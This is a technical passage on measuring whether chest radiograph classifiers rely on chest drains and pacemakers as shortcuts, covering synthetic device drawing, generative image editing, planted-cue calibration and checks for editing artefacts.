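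A generative model can adapt the device to the patient's anatomy, but it may also add disease. Weng and colleagues used one to insert drains, which raised their fully biased model's score by 0.22. They knew of no earlier work that measured reliance on a shortcut this way. Apart from work with diffusion models, no later study seems to insert drains or pacemakers into radiographs to test a disease classifier. The drawing methods below come from research on finding catheters.

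### How bright the device should be

A device absorbs a fixed share of the X-rays that would otherwise have reached the detector behind it. If their intensity was *I*, the device reduces it to

*I*′ = *I* · exp(−μ*t*)

where *t* is the thickness of the device along the beam and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

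ln *I*′ = ln *I* − μ*t*

If μ*t* is 0.2, the device reduces the intensity by 18 per cent. It removes 181 units where 1,000 would otherwise reach the detector through the lung, and 18 where only 100 would get through the heart. The logarithm of the intensity falls by 0.2 in both places.

A device inside the body also displaces air or tissue. This hardly matters in the air of a pneumothorax. In the chest wall, however, a tube replaces soft tissue, so the image shows only the difference between their attenuation coefficients. Plastic and soft tissue absorb similar amounts of X-rays, so manufacturers add a strip of denser material to make the tube visible.

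Display software usually takes the logarithm of the intensity and inverts it, so that dense objects look white. If the displayed brightness is *B* = *a* − *b* · ln *I*, the device changes it to

*B*′ = *B* + *b*μ*t*

On such an image, the right way to draw a tube is to add the same amount of brightness everywhere along it, for a given thickness. Two other common ways of combining images give the wrong contrast, as an example with a brightness of 60 over the lung and 200 over the heart shows:

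| Drawing rule | Over the lung | Over the heart |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20 grey levels | 60 → 80 (+20) | 200 → 220 (+20) |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 60 → 72 (+12) | 200 → 240 (+40) |
| Blend with 10 per cent white | 60 → 79.5 (+19.5) | 200 → 205.5 (+5.5) |

Blending also fades the anatomy under the tube. Adding brightness leaves a lung edge visible through the tube, unless the resulting pixel values exceed the maximum of 255 and the software reduces them to 255.

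Most display software does more than take a logarithm, so simply adding a synthetic device to the image is only approximate. A tone curve that compresses the brightest areas makes a real tube fainter over the spine than over the lung. Edge sharpening leaves a narrow halo along a real tube but not along one added afterwards. Local contrast equalisation adjusts the brightness of each area according to its surroundings, so the same tube can look different in two places. Scattered X-rays reduce the contrast further, especially behind thick tissue.

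Inserting the device into the raw detector readings before any of this processing would avoid most of these problems, but public collections generally contain processed images. The tester can instead measure how much brighter real drains from the same collection are than the tissue beside them, over both dark and bright backgrounds, and give the drawn drains the same contrast.

### A worked method for drawing catheters

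Yi, Babyn and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic catheter detection in pediatric X-ray images using a scale-recurrent network*, drew catheters on radiographs to train a network to find real ones. Marking thin tubes by hand is slow, and a program that draws a tube already knows where it is. They used 2,515 frontal radiographs of adults and proceeded as follows:

1. Define the cross-section of a hollow tube, with a weakly absorbing wall and a strongly absorbing strip.
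2. Calculate how much material parallel X-rays would pass through at each point across the tube.
3. Choose random points on the radiograph and join them with a smooth curve.
4. Draw along the curve, using the result of step 2 as the tip of the brush.
5. Add the tube to the radiograph with a random weight between 0.15 and 0.35.

Step 2 explains why a drain often appears as two parallel lines. For a tube with outer radius *R* and inner radius *r*, a ray that passes at distance *s* from the centre crosses this much wall:

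*w*(*s*) = 2 · (√(*R*² − *s*²) − √(*r*² − *s*²)) if *s* is less than *r*

*w*(*s*) = 2 · √(*R*² − *s*²) if *s* is between *r* and *R*

In a tube with an outer radius of 3 mm and an inner radius of 2 mm, a ray through the centre crosses 2 mm of wall, while one that grazes the inner surface crosses 4.5 mm. The tube is therefore brighter near its sides, and the strip adds a third line, neither of which a plain white band reproduces. The position of the third line depends on how the tube is turned, so Yi and colleagues calculated the profile at several angles.

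They trained the network on these images and tested it on 35 radiographs of babies less than four weeks old. It detected real catheters better than two comparison networks did, although it missed parts of some feeding tubes and marked the side of a rib cage as a catheter. This is evidence that drawn tubes share useful features with real ones, but it does not show that a disease classifier trained on real drains would respond similarly to a drawn one.

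Some of Yi and colleagues' choices would need changing for a reliance test. If the tube and the radiograph were both on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights correspond to a peak of 38 to 89 grey levels, while real devices in the children's radiographs in *PCXR-Copilot* differed from nearby tissue by 29 grey levels on average. Yi and colleagues also equalised the radiographs' contrast, apparently before adding the tubes, so the drawn tubes did not go through the same processing as real ones.

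Random paths are another problem, because a real drain enters through the side of the chest. *Endotracheal Tube Detection and Segmentation in Chest Radiographs using Synthetic Data* (2019) shows how to place a device more realistically. It uses a network to outline the collarbones, finds the windpipe from their position and draws a breathing tube there. A program could place drains in the same way, using outlines of the ribs and lungs.

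### Pacemakers in healthy radiographs

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to insert pacemakers into healthy radiographs, which they used to test models that outline the lungs rather than models that diagnose disease. The caption they gave RadEdit described a pacemaker on the left with its leads in the expected position and an otherwise unremarkable chest. They applied the caption only inside the lung outlines. After filtering, 744 images remained.

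The less robust model was trained on 911 radiographs of mostly healthy patients, and the more robust one on 169,206 radiographs with many kinds of abnormality. Both models' outlines were less accurate after the edit. The table gives the Dice score between each model's outline and the correct one, as a percentage, and a distance between the two outlines, where higher is worse.

| Model | Dice, real images | Dice, pacemaker inserted | Distance, real images | Distance, pacemaker inserted |
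|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mostly healthy patients | 97.4 | 85.0 | 6.1 | 49.8 |
| Trained on varied patients | 95.5 | 87.3 | 11.6 | 29.5 |

In the published examples, the first model's lung outline excludes the pacemaker, as if the lung stopped there. But this exclusion cannot explain the whole 12.4-point drop in Dice score. If the lungs cover 400 cm² of the image and the pacemaker covers 20 cm² of them, excluding it lowers the score by only about 3 points. Either the models also missed lung around the device, or the edit altered the lungs so that the original outline no longer fitted. The more robust model's 8.2-point drop is consistent with either explanation.

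The result shows that a pacemaker can disrupt lung segmentation. It is not evidence of a diagnostic shortcut, because neither model was making a diagnosis. The less robust model probably failed because it had seen too few pacemakers to learn that the lung continues behind them, rather than because it had learned to rely on them.

### Controls for an inserted device

If drawing a drain on a radiograph raises the pneumothorax score, the model may be responding to extra brightness or a new edge rather than to a device. For pneumothorax in particular, a thin tube drawn parallel to the chest wall could also look like the edge of a collapsed lung.

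A useful control is an object of equal brightness that is not a device. The tester can cut the drawn tube into short pieces and scatter them over the same lung, which keeps the added brightness and most of the edges but removes the long tube shape. The tester can also insert letters. Yi and colleagues found that training on drawn lines alone made their network confuse catheters with the letters on radiographs, so they added a separate class for text.

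Another control puts the same tube in an impossible position, such as straight across both lungs and the heart. Here are invented results for one healthy radiograph:

| Version | Logit | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.0 | |
| Drain in a normal position | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Same tube, cut up and scattered | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Same tube, impossible position | −1.2 | +1.8 |

The intact drain raises the score by 1.4 logits more than the scattered pieces do, so brightness and edges explain only a small part of the effect. The pieces may still look somewhat like tubes, in which case the response to the device itself is larger than 1.4 logits. The score also rises when the drain is in an impossible position, which suggests that the model responds to a tube almost wherever it lies. This result is compatible with reliance on the device and makes it unlikely that the normally placed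 drain raised the score only by looking like a lung edge. If the effect had disappeared in the impossible position, the model might have learned where drains usually lie, or the normally placed drain might have looked like disease.

The tester should also vary the contrast, for instance by drawing the same drain at 0, 25, 50, 100 and 150 per cent of the brightness of real ones. At 0 per cent the score must exactly equal the original. If it does not, the software has changed something else, perhaps by resizing or recompressing the image. An effect that grows steadily with contrast and is clear at 100 per cent is good evidence that the model relies on the drain, but one that appears only at 150 per cent is little evidence of how the model responds to drains in hospital images.

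These tests should include both healthy patients and patients with an untreated pneumothorax. A model that predicts pneumothorax from either the drain or the disease itself will respond to an inserted drain only in healthy patients, while a model that needs both cues will respond only in patients with the disease. The diseased patients must be untreated because a second drain may add little to the effect of the first. In these patients, the tester should also keep the inserted drain away from the lung edge.

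### Planting a shortcut to calibrate the test

Even with good controls, a test may show no effect because it cannot detect one. Testers can check for this by training a network on images with a planted shortcut, so that they know the right answer in advance.

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) inserts watermarks into the images, using a different symbol for each of five findings. In training, 81 per cent of the images carry the symbols of the findings they show, 9 per cent carry the symbols of the findings they do not show, and 10 per cent carry none. One of the test sets serves as an insertion test by putting a finding's symbol on every image without that finding. A network that relies on the symbols should do very badly on it.

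In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert images, half of them with the disease. They compared three kinds of planted cue: faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square whose position varied. They also varied how strongly the cue was associated with the disease in training, then tested the networks on images where the cue was equally common with and without the disease.

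The table shows the difference in sensitivity (the share of pneumothoraces detected) between images with the cue and images without it.

| Link between cue and disease in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in training | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

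A difference of 1.00 means that the network detected every pneumothorax with the cue and none without it. These comparisons are between different patients, but researchers can assign a planted cue at random, so the groups need not differ in other ways, unlike patients with and without real drains.

The first row shows why the calibration needs a network trained without the cue. Adding noise changed that network's sensitivity by 0.13, even though it could not have learned the noise as a shortcut. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise damaged useful texture in the images. Adding squares barely changed sensitivity, so a difference of 0.13 would suggest a shortcut if the cue were a square, but not if it were noise.

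Their results also show that testing a model on cue-free images can reveal little about how much it relies on the cue. On images without squares, the network trained with a moving square on every diseased image had an AUROC of 0.70, only slightly lower than the 0.75 of the network trained without the cue. When squares were equally common in diseased and healthy test images, the first network's AUROC was 0.55. It had learned a good deal about pneumothorax, but the square usually had more influence on its predictions.

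For an insertion test, a tester can plant drawn drains in device-free training images and calculate roughly how large the effect should be. Let *p* be the share of diseased training images with the drain and *q* the share of healthy ones. If the drain is otherwise unrelated to the anatomy, a network that weighs all the evidence correctly should have a device effect of

Δ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

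The expected effect is zero when a drain appears in 50 per cent of both diseased and healthy images, 2.2 logits when it appears in 75 per cent of diseased and 25 per cent of healthy images, and 4.4 logits when the figures are 90 and 10 per cent. Real networks will not match these values exactly, because they may learn the drain more easily than the disease or not learn it at all. But if the measured effect does not grow across networks trained with stronger associations, either the networks have not learned the cue or the test is not measuring reliance.

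### Why a square is easier than a drain

An insertion test that works on squares can still fail on drains, because a model trained on hospital images has learned from real drains and a drawn drain only imitates them. With squares, the tester can insert exactly what the network saw in training, so the test checks the measurement but not the quality of the drawing.

Networks also learn some cues more readily than others. At the 75 per cent level, the moving square had about half the effect of the fixed one. A pacemaker's metal box, which usually lies below a collarbone, is more like the fixed square. A drain is more like the moving one, and its length and curve also vary. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) found that a network's reliance on a planted cue correlated with the cue's visual complexity. The cues in that study included semi-transparent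 curved lines, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). Such lines resemble a drain more than a square does. According to the survey, the method still needs testing on natural shortcuts.

Thin tubes are also easy to lose or confuse with something else. Yi and colleagues drew feeding tubes 9 pixels wide on images 512 pixels across. At the 224-pixel size that Boland and colleagues used, those tubes would be about 4 pixels wide. Catheters, ribs and ECG wires look alike at small scales, according to Yi and colleagues, but a solid square with sharp corners resembles none of them.

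Planting drawn drains instead of squares makes the calibration more realistic, especially if the tester reserves some tube shapes for the test. Drawn drains still differ from real ones, so the tester can run the edited images through a drain detector trained on real drains. If the detector misses most of the drawn drains, a pneumothorax model that does not respond to them may still rely on real drains.

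## How editing artefacts mislead the test and how to detect them

Unlike a program that only draws a drain, a generative editor can change other parts of the radiograph. Each test subtracts one score from another, so any unintended change becomes part of the measured device effect. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* reran three editors on the same 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding. RadEdit made an unintended change in 7 per cent of its edits, InstructX2X in 8 per cent and PRISM in 9 per cent. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image checked 240 of RadEdit's edits and found almost the same rate (7.1 per cent). All the requests concerned diseases, so the rates for devices may differ.

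### Which way each fault pushes the result

The table shows how each fault distorts the apparent reliance on a device that raises the disease score.

| Fault | Erasing the device | Erasing the disease, keeping the device | Inserting a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit is incomplete | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| The edit also changes what usually accompanies its target | Too high | Too low | Too high |
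| A side effect lowers the disease score | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| A side effect raises the disease score | Too low | Too high | Too high |

If an editor removes only part of a drain, the model's pneumothorax score falls less than it should, and the model seems to rely on drains less than it does. If the editor is meant to remove a pneumothorax but leaves part of it, the model may correctly detect what remains, and the tester will wrongly attribute the detection to the drain.

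A side effect that shifts every edited score by the same amount *c* distorts erasing and inserting in opposite directions. If the true device effect is δ, then

effect measured by erasing = δ − *c*

effect measured by inserting = δ + *c*

The average of the two is δ, and half the difference is *c*. For Weng and colleagues' fully biased pacemaker model, erasing gave an effect of 0.40 and inserting gave 0.26. A side effect of −0.07 would explain the gap and leave a true effect of 0.33. But their balanced pacemaker model, tested the same way, gives a side effect of only about +0.015. A uniform shift is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the biased model was much more sensitive to the editing. The calculation is also rough because these effects are probabilities.

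### Disease and device that disappear together

Pérez-García and colleagues tried LANCE, which edits the whole image according to a caption, without a mask. When they used it to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain, which they attribute to correlations in the training images. In a second radiograph, LANCE kept most of the drain but made it look more like a wire. It also failed to remove the pneumothorax, altered the heart and added parts of a face and arms.

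The first of these errors gives false reassurance. If no drain is left in the image, even a model that relies entirely on drains will give a negative result and pass the test.

Pérez-García and colleagues measured how much LANCE disturbs the anatomy by adding oedema (fluid in the lungs) to healthy radiographs and comparing a segmentation network's lung outlines on the edited images with the original outlines. They also tried two ways of encoding the original image as noise before editing. One finds a single noise image from which the model can regenerate the radiograph. The other, RadEdit's usual method, stores a correction for every step.

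| Images | Encoding | Dice score (%) | Distance between outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 95.5 | 11.6 |
| LANCE | Single noise image | 78.9 | 65.1 |
| LANCE | Stored corrections | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| RadEdit | Single noise image | 86.2 | 39.8 |
| RadEdit | Stored corrections | 93.9 | 22.8 |

Oedema makes lungs harder to outline, so even a perfect edit could lower the Dice score. But with the same caption, RadEdit's usual version lost only 1.6 points, while LANCE lost about 15 to 17. Stored corrections barely helped LANCE, and RadEdit with masks but no stored corrections scored nine points below the original, so RadEdit needed both. A shifted lung border is especially harmful in a pneumothorax test, because the diagnosis depends on the position of the lung's edge.

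DiffEdit restricts its changes to a mask, which it generates by comparing the diffusion model's predictions under the original caption and the new one. Pérez-García and colleagues tried to use it to remove only the pneumothorax from images that also showed a drain. Its masks had a Dice score of 18.4 per cent against the annotators' outlines. Tuning the settings separately for each image raised the score to 33.8 per cent, but that requires already having the correct outlines. The masks often missed parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain. Missing parts of the pneumothorax leaves disease in the edited image, which exaggerates the tested model's reliance on drains. Including the drain in the mask can erase it from the image and conceal that reliance.

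A 2025 workshop paper by several of PRISM's developers, *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, found the same problem with pacemakers. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on MIMIC-CXR and edited images with LANCE. When they asked for a radiograph without an enlarged heart, the pacemaker disappeared as well. Other devices stayed, although the training captions used the single term "support devices" for all devices. PRISM made the same error after training on CheXpert, so the cause is probably not specific to one dataset.

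The new caption contributes to this because it mentions only what should change. The generator fills in the rest from the image and from associations it has learned. For instance, changing the patient's age also changed the fluid around the lung. Kumar and colleagues present this as a way to discover hidden relationships in a dataset, and it may well be useful for that. But it makes the editor unsuitable for a test that has to change the heart and keep the pacemaker, unless a mask protects the device.

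### Traces, seams and unfamiliar texture

The inpainting tool can change a model's answer even when the mask stays the same. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, erased lesions from several kinds of medical image, including chest radiographs, and asked models whether the lesion was present. When LaMa filled the gaps, Google's Gemini 4 Argon still reported the lesion in 32.8 per cent of the images. With TELEA, an older method that leaves a smooth patch, it did so in 8.8 per cent. Gurram attributes the drop to the model recognising the smooth patches as edits. If so, many of its correct answers with TELEA were responses to the patch rather than to the missing lesion.

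A network can also learn to use such patches. Gurram trained one version of a model on data in which every edit had erased a lesion. He then used TELEA to edit 125 images outside the lesions, leaving the lesions intact. The model classified 43.2 per cent of these images as having no lesion, apparently because it had learned to associate editing with the absence of a lesion. Adding edits that left lesions intact to the training data reduced this to between 16 and 23 per cent. A hospital's disease model will rarely have trained on edited images, but a device detector that a tester trains on them could easily learn the same association.

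Diffusion models may instead put back what the mask removed. One of Gurram's models falsely detected a lesion in 45 of the images edited with Stable Diffusion, and in 41 of them the detection was at the edited site. Gurram could not tell whether some of the lesion remained, the generator had created new lesion-like tissue, or neither had happened.

Hard borders are easier to measure. In one of Pérez-García and colleagues' examples, DiffEdit added an area of dense lung that should have merged with the outline of the heart, but left a visible gap between them. *Falcon* (2026) measures discontinuity around the edited region of X-ray images. Its score was 0.031 for real images, 0.061 for edited ones and 0.486 when zeros replaced the removed region. Editing therefore left far less discontinuity than blanking the region, but still about twice that of real images. The score does not measure whether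 a disease model would respond to the discontinuity.

### Changes to the whole image

RadEdit, PRISM and many other editors work on a compressed version of the radiograph and decode it at the end, which changes the image even if the user requests no edit. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022), Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues passed 1,000 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and 1,000 from CheXpert through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and decodes images. The structural similarity to the originals was 0.93 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.85 for CheXpert, where 1 means identical. A radiologist rated 100 of the MIMIC-CXR reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 on average.

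Most devices were well preserved, but some wires and parts of devices became too blurred to trace, and the small printed text was scrambled in almost every image. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models beat GANs on Medical Images* (2022) also found that a different autoencoder blurred letters and reduced sharpness in chest radiographs. If a test erases the disease and keeps a thin wire, this blurring can weaken the cue the test is meant to preserve. If a model relies on printed text, scrambling it can change the score and make the model seem to rely on a device.

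Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* that passing radiographs through an autoencoder without editing them lowered a classifier's predictions by 0.12 for images with the disease and 0.04 for images without it. If a tester used this autoencoder to erase devices from diseased images and compared the results with the untouched originals, a model that ignored devices would seem to have a device effect of 0.12. That is nearly as large as the 0.14 effect in Weng and colleagues' partly biased pacemaker model, which had a real shortcut in its training data. However, Cohen and colleagues compressed each radiograph to just 4,608 numbers, so an autoencoder that compresses less should change the predictions less.

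*The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) compared five families of autoencoders on four medical datasets and found that classifiers did as well on decoded images as on originals. The information needed for a diagnosis therefore mostly survives. But a classifier can rank decoded images just as accurately while giving all of them lower scores, and a device test measures such changes in score.

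One remedy is to paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion*, this reduced the average error in areas that should not have changed from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Pasting can create a new seam, so the method fades the mask's edge over eight pixels.

### Edits that satisfy only the guiding classifier

Some editing methods change an image until a classifier gives the desired answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that following the classifier's gradient pixel by pixel can change its prediction while the image looks the same to a person, which is known as an adversarial attack. Their own method instead changes a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns back into a full image. Invisible changes are less likely because the decoder can produce only fairly natural images, but an edit may still remove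 only the feature the classifier uses and leave the rest of the object.

The error an edit introduces depends on which classifier guides it. A separate device classifier, as in FastDiME, may stop detecting a tube before all of it has been removed, which makes the measured device effect too small. If the disease model guides the edit, the software looks for the changes that most easily shift that model's score. A large shift is then almost certain, and it may have nothing to do with the device. The disease model should therefore not be used to make the images it is tested on.

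### Six checks, in order

The first two checks measure what the software does to the score by itself. The others show whether the edit changed the right thing.

1. Encode and decode each radiograph without editing it, and record the new score.
2. Make a sham edit of the same size and shape where there is no device.
3. Run an independent detector to see whether the device has gone.
4. Run an independent disease reader to see whether the disease is still there.
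5. Show the images to radiologists who do not know which ones are edited.
6. Compare the edited images with real radiographs, including pairs taken before and after a doctor inserted the device.

Suppose a model gives a radiograph a logit of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 after decoding alone, 1.6 after a sham edit and 0.7 after the editor removes the drain. The final logit is 1.3 below the original but only 0.9 below the sham edit. Of the remaining 0.4, decoding accounts for 0.2 and filling the region for 0.2. The sham image has also gone through the decoder, so subtracting the decoding loss from the 0.9 would count it twice.

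In a useful variation, Gurram pastes the original pixels of the erased object back into the edited image. The score should then return almost to its starting value. If it does not, the edit has changed something outside the object that affects the model's output. In one of his tests with LaMa, the model reported 4.2 per cent of intact lesions as absent after an edit elsewhere in the image, and 7.0 per cent after he had erased the lesion and pasted it back. For a drain, this control has the advantage of keeping the edit in its actual position, near the edge of the lung.

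The device detector should be separate from any classifier that guided the edit, and the tester should first try it on real images that show disease without a device. PRISM's ambiguous result shows why this trial is needed, since a detector that uses the disease as a sign of a device may keep detecting the device after the edit has removed it. Measuring contrast is simpler and can find bright traces that a detector misses. Gurram's quality control accepted an erasure only if the region's contrast with its surroundings fell to at most 35 per cent of its original value or to a negligible level. The average device removal in *PCXR-Copilot* left a third of the difference in brightness, so it would only just pass by that standard.

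To check that the edit has left the pneumothorax unchanged, the tester can use a network that outlines it and compare the outlines before and after the edit. This network must not rely on the drain. If it does, its outline will change when the drain is removed, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the edit altered the lung in the image. The reference model from the reverse test is a candidate, although it may still rely slightly on drains.

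### What radiologists can and cannot see

Radiologists are better at recognising leftover disease than at noticing an edit. Gurram showed two trainee physicians 128 images, half of them edited, and they could hardly distinguish the two (AUROC 0.54 and 0.55). A ResNet-18 that he trained to detect edits elsewhere in the image reached 0.83. An edit that a reader cannot see may therefore leave traces that a network can use, and only the sham edit shows whether the disease model responds to them.

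The two physicians reported the finding in 54.7 per cent of their readings of images from which software had erased it. They also reported it in 23 of 64 readings (36 per cent) of images that had never contained it, according to the sum of Gurram's results for the separate image types. The first figure therefore does not show that more than half of the erasures failed. For chest radiographs, they reported the finding in 9 of 12 readings after erasure and 7 of 12 readings of unedited images without the lesion. Twelve readings are too few to show how much disease remained, but they do show that a reader study needs real disease-free images for comparison.

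A study of device edits could show readers originals, sham edits, images with the device erased and real device-free images in random order. For each image, the readers would say whether they see the device and whether they see the disease. They should also mark the location of anything they report, because a "yes" alone may refer to a second device or a different finding.

### Real pairs and their own confounding

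A radiograph taken before the patient received the device provides an unedited comparison. For a pacemaker, the tester can erase the device from the first radiograph after the operation and compare the model's score for that edited image with its score for the last radiograph before the operation. If nothing else changed between the two radiographs, large differences across many patients would suggest that the edit is at fault.

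Two radiographs of the same patient, taken before and after a device is placed, usually differ in more than the device. *Spatially Gated Diffusion* trained its editor on pairs with the same projection and no newly reported device or unrelated finding, but still lists differences in acquisition, positioning, how deeply the patient breathed in, treatment and unrecorded findings as limitations. With a drain, treatment is the largest problem, because the lung re-expands, which lowers the disease score in the later image and can hide a device effect.

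Pairs of radiographs taken before and after a doctor removes the drain are a useful addition. The lung has usually re-expanded in both, so they measure the device effect in a healthy lung. These pairs have different confounders. The lung may collapse again after removal, which would raise the score of the drain-free image, and the patient may by then be well enough to stand for the radiograph, which can change the projection. The comparison is more convincing if a blinded reader finds the lungs unchanged and the projection is the same, though the pairs that meet these conditions may not represent all patients.

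### Why quality and agreement scores cannot validate an edit

Many studies assess edited images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This passes two sets of images through a pretrained network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the numbers that come out:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID compares two sets of images as a whole, never an edited radiograph with its own original. An editor that returned every image unchanged would have an FID of 0 against the originals, the best possible value, without removing a single drain. Using a version of FID, *Falcon* reports 6.72 for its edited images, 4.08 for one set of real images against another, and 32.74 for images with a region set to zero. These figures are good evidence that the edits are not grossly unrealistic, but they cannot show that a particular object was removed or that the disease beside it was preserved.

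Measures that compare each image with its original tend to give better scores to smaller changes. *Spatially Gated Diffusion* reports results for a version of its editor trained without the objective of completing the requested change. This version had the lowest error in protected areas of all those tested (0.0071, against 0.0075 for the full editor), but only 77.8 per cent of its edits were valid, compared with 93.5 per cent for the full editor. If the software pastes the original pixels back outside its own mask, the error there is always zero, even when the mask is in the wrong place.

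The workshop study by Kumar and colleagues evaluated edits with two measures of similarity and a classifier that checked whether the requested attribute had changed. For disease edits, their method did better than an older one on all three. None of the three tests whether a pacemaker is still there after the edit. If the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts, an edit that erased both could even score better on it.

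The same objection applies to RadEdit's filter, which compares the change in the image with the change in the caption. The filter comes from BioViL-T, whose text encoder also interprets the captions for RadEdit's diffusion model. If that encoder links a normal chest with the absence of drains, the editor may remove a drain and the filter may score the removal as an improvement. Pérez-García and colleagues also say the filter is not suited to detecting the artefacts that LANCE and DiffEdit produce. Such scores can help discard obvious failures, but the remaining edits still need the six checks.

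### Correcting for devices that remain

If a detector or reader finds that the device is still present in a share *r* of the edited images, the average effect is a mixture:

Δ = (1 − *r*) · Δ(complete) + *r* · Δ(failed)

Suppose the average effect is 0.14 and the device remains in 30 per cent of the edited images. If the failed edits did not change the score, the average effect among complete removals is 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20. This also estimates the average effect of complete removal across all the images, provided that the failures do not differ from the successes in any other relevant way.

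The next table shows what happens when either assumption is wrong.

| Effect measured in failed edits | Effect that complete removal would have had in those images | Effect among complete removals | Effect in all images if every removal had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the failed edits removed enough of the device to lower the score by 0.10, so less of the average drop comes from the complete removals, which lowered the score by an average of (0.14 − 0.3 · 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.16. In the third row, the editor failed on the devices that influence the model most, perhaps because they are large and bright. In the fourth row, it instead failed on faint tubes that the model ignores.

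Scaling up the result of a partial removal would not solve the problem, because the effect may not be proportional to the amount removed. When Gurram erased half of each lesion, one of his models lowered its log-odds for the lesion by 4.05 on average, which was 29 per cent of the 14.10 drop after a complete erasure. A different model could respond mainly to the tip of a drain, so that erasing the tip alone would produce nearly all of the effect.

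The estimate of *r* also depends on the detector's accuracy. Suppose the detector reports a device in 30 per cent of the edited images, but finds only 90 per cent of remaining devices and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of clean images. The true share is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25, and the corrected effect is 0.14 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.19. If the results for individual images are reliable, the tester can average the successful and failed edits separately and check whether the failed edits had no effect. The confidence interval should come from resampling patients and repeating the whole calculation, because both the average effect and *r* are uncertain.

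In Weng and colleagues' fully biased models, incomplete removal is a good explanation for why removing drains had a smaller effect than inserting them, but it cannot explain the difference for pacemakers. Removing drains changed the device classifier's score by an average of only 0.22. If each removal had either changed that score by 1 or failed completely, 78 per cent would have failed, and correcting for those failures would raise the device effect from 0.04 to 0.04 / 0.22 = 0.18, close to the 0.22 they measured by inserting drains. Removing pacemakers changed the device score by 0.76, and the same correction raises the effect from 0.40 to 0.53, further from the 0.26 they measured by insertion.
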